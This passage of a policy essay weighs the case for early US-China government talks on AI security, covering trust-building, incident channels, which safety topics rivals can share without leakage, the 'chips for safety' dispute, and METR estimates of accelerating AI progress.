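*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, adds a third reason, the two countries' history of engagement. The lack of such a history impeded American cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND concludes that American experts should meet Chinese ones now, even if they do little more than repeat what they already agree on.

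These are only a few cases, and governments that let their experts meet may already be more willing to cooperate, so the meetings might be a sign of good prospects and not a cause. The first two reasons also fit AI less well. One engineer can describe a bomb's lock to another, but nobody yet has a simple and complete method for making an advanced AI model safe.

Personal relationships have limits in a crisis, too. Joseph Prueher knew senior Chinese officers when he was ambassador in 2001, but his embassy still could not get through. American officials also change jobs often, and the two who led the American side in Geneva served a president who left office eight months later.

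Chinese experts who would hesitate to speak to Americans on their own initiative can do so when their leader has approved the subject. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the October 2026 panel reported by China Daily that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China". Securing that approval is a better reason to start official talks early than the hope that two delegation leaders will come to trust each other.

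In nuclear security, relationships between experts have outlasted official cooperation but have not so far restored it. In about 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official contacts, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, but experts from both countries met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026.

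### From small promises to larger ones

The remaining argument for an early start is that smaller agreements have to come before larger ones. A government will accept an agreement that requires major concessions only if it expects the other side to keep its word. It learns whether the other side does so from smaller agreements, each of which takes time to make and to observe, so two governments that might want a large agreement in five years need to start on small ones now.

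Bucknall and colleagues mention a case that fits, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The treaty came into force in 1990.

Sceptics answer that keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a government would keep a hard one. China and the United States may both honour the Lima statement because neither ever wanted a computer to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet example has the same weakness, since by 1988 relations were already improving for other reasons. Unlike the Lima statement, however, the experiment involved each side letting foreign scientists with instruments onto a secret site. A small step is informative if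 it requires a sacrifice or if the other side can check it.

Small steps also show whether two bureaucracies can agree on a text, translate it and carry it out, even when the text demands little. Progress of this kind is uneven. Ryan Hass, who has spent seven years in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, calls it "very jagged" in Brookings' recorded conversation with David Edelman. Several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. An early start gives the two sides more chances at a good meeting, but it also makes it easy to defend a dialogue that is making no progress.

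Edelman doubts that trust has to come first. He says the talks have always rested on mutual interest, because the governments do not trust each other on these subjects. If he is right, the two countries could reach a fairly large agreement as soon as both feared the same thing, even without a series of smaller promises first.

### What early talks might cost

A leader who has announced a dialogue may feel less pressure to pass laws or to make companies test their models. Democratic senators had this danger in mind when they told Trump that Congress should not wait for a deal with China. So far, the events of 2026 do not support this concern. Between the Beijing summit and mid-July, Trump signed an executive order on how AI companies would work with the government to manage the risks of their models, and MacCarthy and Schonander thought this gave American officials something to bring to the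 talks. The dialogue may even have encouraged action, since officials with no policy at home would have had little to describe.

A channel might also make people less careful. RAND's commentary cites a nuclear precedent. American officials hesitated to give Pakistan PALs because they feared that a country with better control over its weapons would keep them at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger. RAND sees a similar risk that American help could make Chinese AI somewhat more reliable, and that the Chinese armed forces would then put it into weapons where it could still fail.

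That concern is mostly about sharing technology. An alert line doesn't make any weapon more reliable, but ministers could still approve a risky system because they expect they could explain an accident afterwards. Regular drills would help, because a line that failed its last test would not reassure anyone.

One government might also cut the channel as a punishment, as China has done with other talks. Opening a channel makes this threat possible, but a government that loses one is usually no worse off than if it had never had it, unless it has come to depend on the channel and let other contacts lapse. The serious harm comes if the cut happens during a crisis and the other government takes it as a sign of hostile plans. The two governments could reduce that risk by separating the incident line from the scheduled meetings, so that cancelling a meeting would leave the line open.

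### What rivals can safely discuss

Leakage is a harder problem because knowledge that makes AI safer can often make it more capable. RAND gives three examples. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same method can train a model to promote Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can hack may help someone train a model that hacks better. Scientists study how models work internally mainly for safety, but this research has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips.

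RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of this themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. It therefore prefers talks on subjects such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. Americans might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it.

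Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, give the most detailed treatment. They ask whether any joint safety work could push forward the most advanced AI in general, or help a rival more than oneself. They also ask whether it could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They apply these four questions to four kinds of work.

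| Kind of work | What makes it attractive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, meaning ways to check claims about a model or data centre | It can be limited to claims that both sides already know about | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems, and a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | They mostly write down existing knowledge | A government may shape the rules to suit its own companies |
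| Infrastructure, such as shared software or computers | It makes research results easier to compare | The same tools may help to build stronger or harmful systems |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Each country can build on the other's tests | Methods that draw out a model's full ability may also improve it, and cyber tests may expose secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Their reasoning is persuasive, but they assessed only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, and a subject may carry little risk because little of importance depends on it.

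The ranking in this research is relevant to the 2026 talks. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, and on who should tell whom about it, falls under protocols. Scott Bessent's hope that the countries would share how they test models before launch falls under evaluations. Bessent proposed the incident channel first, an order the ranking would support.

Whether an exchange is safe depends partly on how much detail it includes. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in comparing tests for false or biased answers, or in joint work on the theory of evaluation. Singer would go further and let officials discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. But he would not let them reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge of biology that goes into some models.

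#### Where the documents overlap

The two countries may have nothing in common even on a subject that is safe to discuss. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Most of the documents came from government bodies or AI companies. The researchers collected them in April 2024, read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages by the risk or kind of regulation discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

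Two team members then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their own differences by discussion. They rated an overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

Researchers found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was also strong on two remedies, using AI to improve safety and consulting companies, scholars and others. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and outside audits, and weak on privacy, legal liability and limits on inputs such as data and computing power.

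On the subjects that most worry the two governments' security officials, the documents overlap less and often use similar words for different things. A Chinese government think tank tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents instead concerned how much more easily someone could build a weapon with the model than with an internet search. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference in a later draft.

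Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless advised the governments to talk about testing for dangerous capabilities and about keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They suggested leaving subjects with more agreement, such as reliability, to standards bodies, which is sensible because companies can settle product standards without diplomats. Their advice to the governments also anticipated Bessent's choice of subject by a year.

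The study's researchers did not formally measure how often their judgments agreed, and much of their American evidence came from a single document, Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked before the paper came out. They acknowledge that common ground in documents doesn't show where talks would do the most good. Guo and Zhang found that testing is closely tied to *anquan* in Chinese policy texts up to 2025, which suggests that the interest in evaluations lasted.

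Scientists have agreed on much more than governments have. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 collection and analysis of statements, quotes a joint call from 2023 for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories did not have to pay for this themselves, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has imposed anything like it.

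### The "chips for safety" dispute

A longer dialogue gives governments more chances to ask for something in return. The best-known proposal is "chips for safety", in which the United States would loosen export controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments, such as limits on open models. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, says Washington should reject any such deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree.

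There is a serious case for the trade. China has little reason to restrict open models, which its companies use to win customers around the world, unless it gets something it values more. The export controls also give the United States less leverage as China learns to make its own processors. If the United States is ever going to relax them, it might get more in return now than in five years.

Critics of the deal object that it is one-sided. Once China has the chips, the United States can't easily take them back, and China could use them to train models for years. In return, China would make a promise that it would have to keep month after month, and Americans would have no reliable way to check that it did. The chips might also help produce the more dangerous models that the promise was supposed to guard against. The deal would look less one-sided with good verification and deliveries in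 small batches that stopped if China broke its word, but without these safeguards the critics have the better argument.

MacCarthy and Schonander apply their rule to Washington as well, saying that the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which is the purpose of the export controls. Many Chinese experts suspect that American safety proposals are meant to do this, so keeping the talks firmly separate from the controls would protect both governments. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls, agrees that even an escalation would not rule out cooperation on safety.

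Besides chips, China might ask for access to American models, which would help Chinese banks and power companies find weaknesses in their own software, just as Mythos helped American ones. But in June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable through an export control order. It later lifted the controls only on Fable 5, the version with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The analyst Paul Triolo called Chinese access "politically radioactive". Still, American negotiators will probably find a request for defensive help harder to dismiss as a change of subject than a request for chips, because it is more closely related to AI security.

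### How quickly an agenda ages

Officials who agree early on what to discuss may find that the technology has changed by the time they meet again. The newest measurement of how fast it is changing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based partly on a combined index of benchmark results. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

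The meetings in Geneva and New York were 859 days apart, with about 505 days in the slower period and 354 in the faster one. Those 2.4 calendar years saw as much progress as roughly 3.2 years at the earlier rate. If the governments waited another 859 days and the faster rate continued, they would miss about 4.5 years of progress at the earlier rate (3.5 to 6.6 years, using the ends of the interval).

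METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more concrete measure of such progress. It estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In METR's earlier results, this length doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would double about four times in 859 days, so if the best model at the first meeting could manage a one-hour task, the best model at the second could manage one of about 16 hours. Progress at this speed also makes the tests too easy, and in January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31.

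The 1.9 figure is for one company. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. At that rate, a new gap of the same length would contain 3.3 years of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may be improving at a different pace. But even at the lower rate, a list of dangerous capabilities drawn up at one meeting would be badly out of date after another gap that long.

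If the two governments had agreed on a detailed list in Geneva in 2024, they would have needed a new one after Mythos and the incidents of the summer of 2026.

This is a stronger argument against fixed lists than against early talks. A schedule of meetings, a duty to answer and a procedure for changing definitions go out of date slowly, and rapid progress makes each month without them riskier. Edelman has noticed that people in Beijing now say AI is moving faster than their own government can follow, a complaint long familiar in Washington. However, fast progress also strengthens one of the objections. RAND's warning about a lead of a few months matters more if those months contain twice as much progress as before, so careless sharing becomes more harmful as talks become more urgent.

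### How much to ask for

Supporters of talks disagree most about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander propose the least ambitious version. Government experts would compare methods and contact each other between meetings about urgent matters, but they would not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". This design reveals little information if the experts are careful, gives neither side a concession to withhold, and could start almost at once. It is also the most likely to turn into talk for its own sake, because neither side commits to anything.

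Singer would confine the talks to extreme risks and expects more from them. He compares AI models to cars, which must pass crash tests before they are sold, and thinks models need some baseline standards too. He also wants the US government to work closely with AI companies, which know their own models best and can tell officials what not to reveal. He acknowledges that the companies have their own interests in any standard. His version has a clearer measure of success, which is whether the countries' tests have become more alike after a year or two.

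Triolo wants the governments to draw red lines around subjects such as AI-assisted hacking, biological threats and military escalation, and to set up a mechanism for managing crises. McGuire and the Democratic senators go further and want agreements that constrain what developers do. The senators also want each country to be able to check the other's compliance. James Andrew Lewis, who rejected arms control as a model at the October panel, thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

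Verified limits would answer two of the main complaints about early talks, because limits are a form of action and verification gives real grounds for reassurance. But nobody can yet verify such limits well. Bucknall and colleagues call methods for verifying how much computing power a developer has used "nascent", and note that any such method would have to withstand physical tampering. Both governments would also have to trust equipment that each had reason to sabotage.

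The designs conflict less than their supporters suggest, because verification research is one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. American and Chinese scientists could do it openly and offer rewards to anyone who found a hidden weakness, without either government promising to limit anything. An early start matters more for this research than for an exchange of views, which the two countries could begin at any time. Inspection methods take years to develop, and if leaders decide after a serious accident that they want limits, they will have to use whatever methods exist by then.
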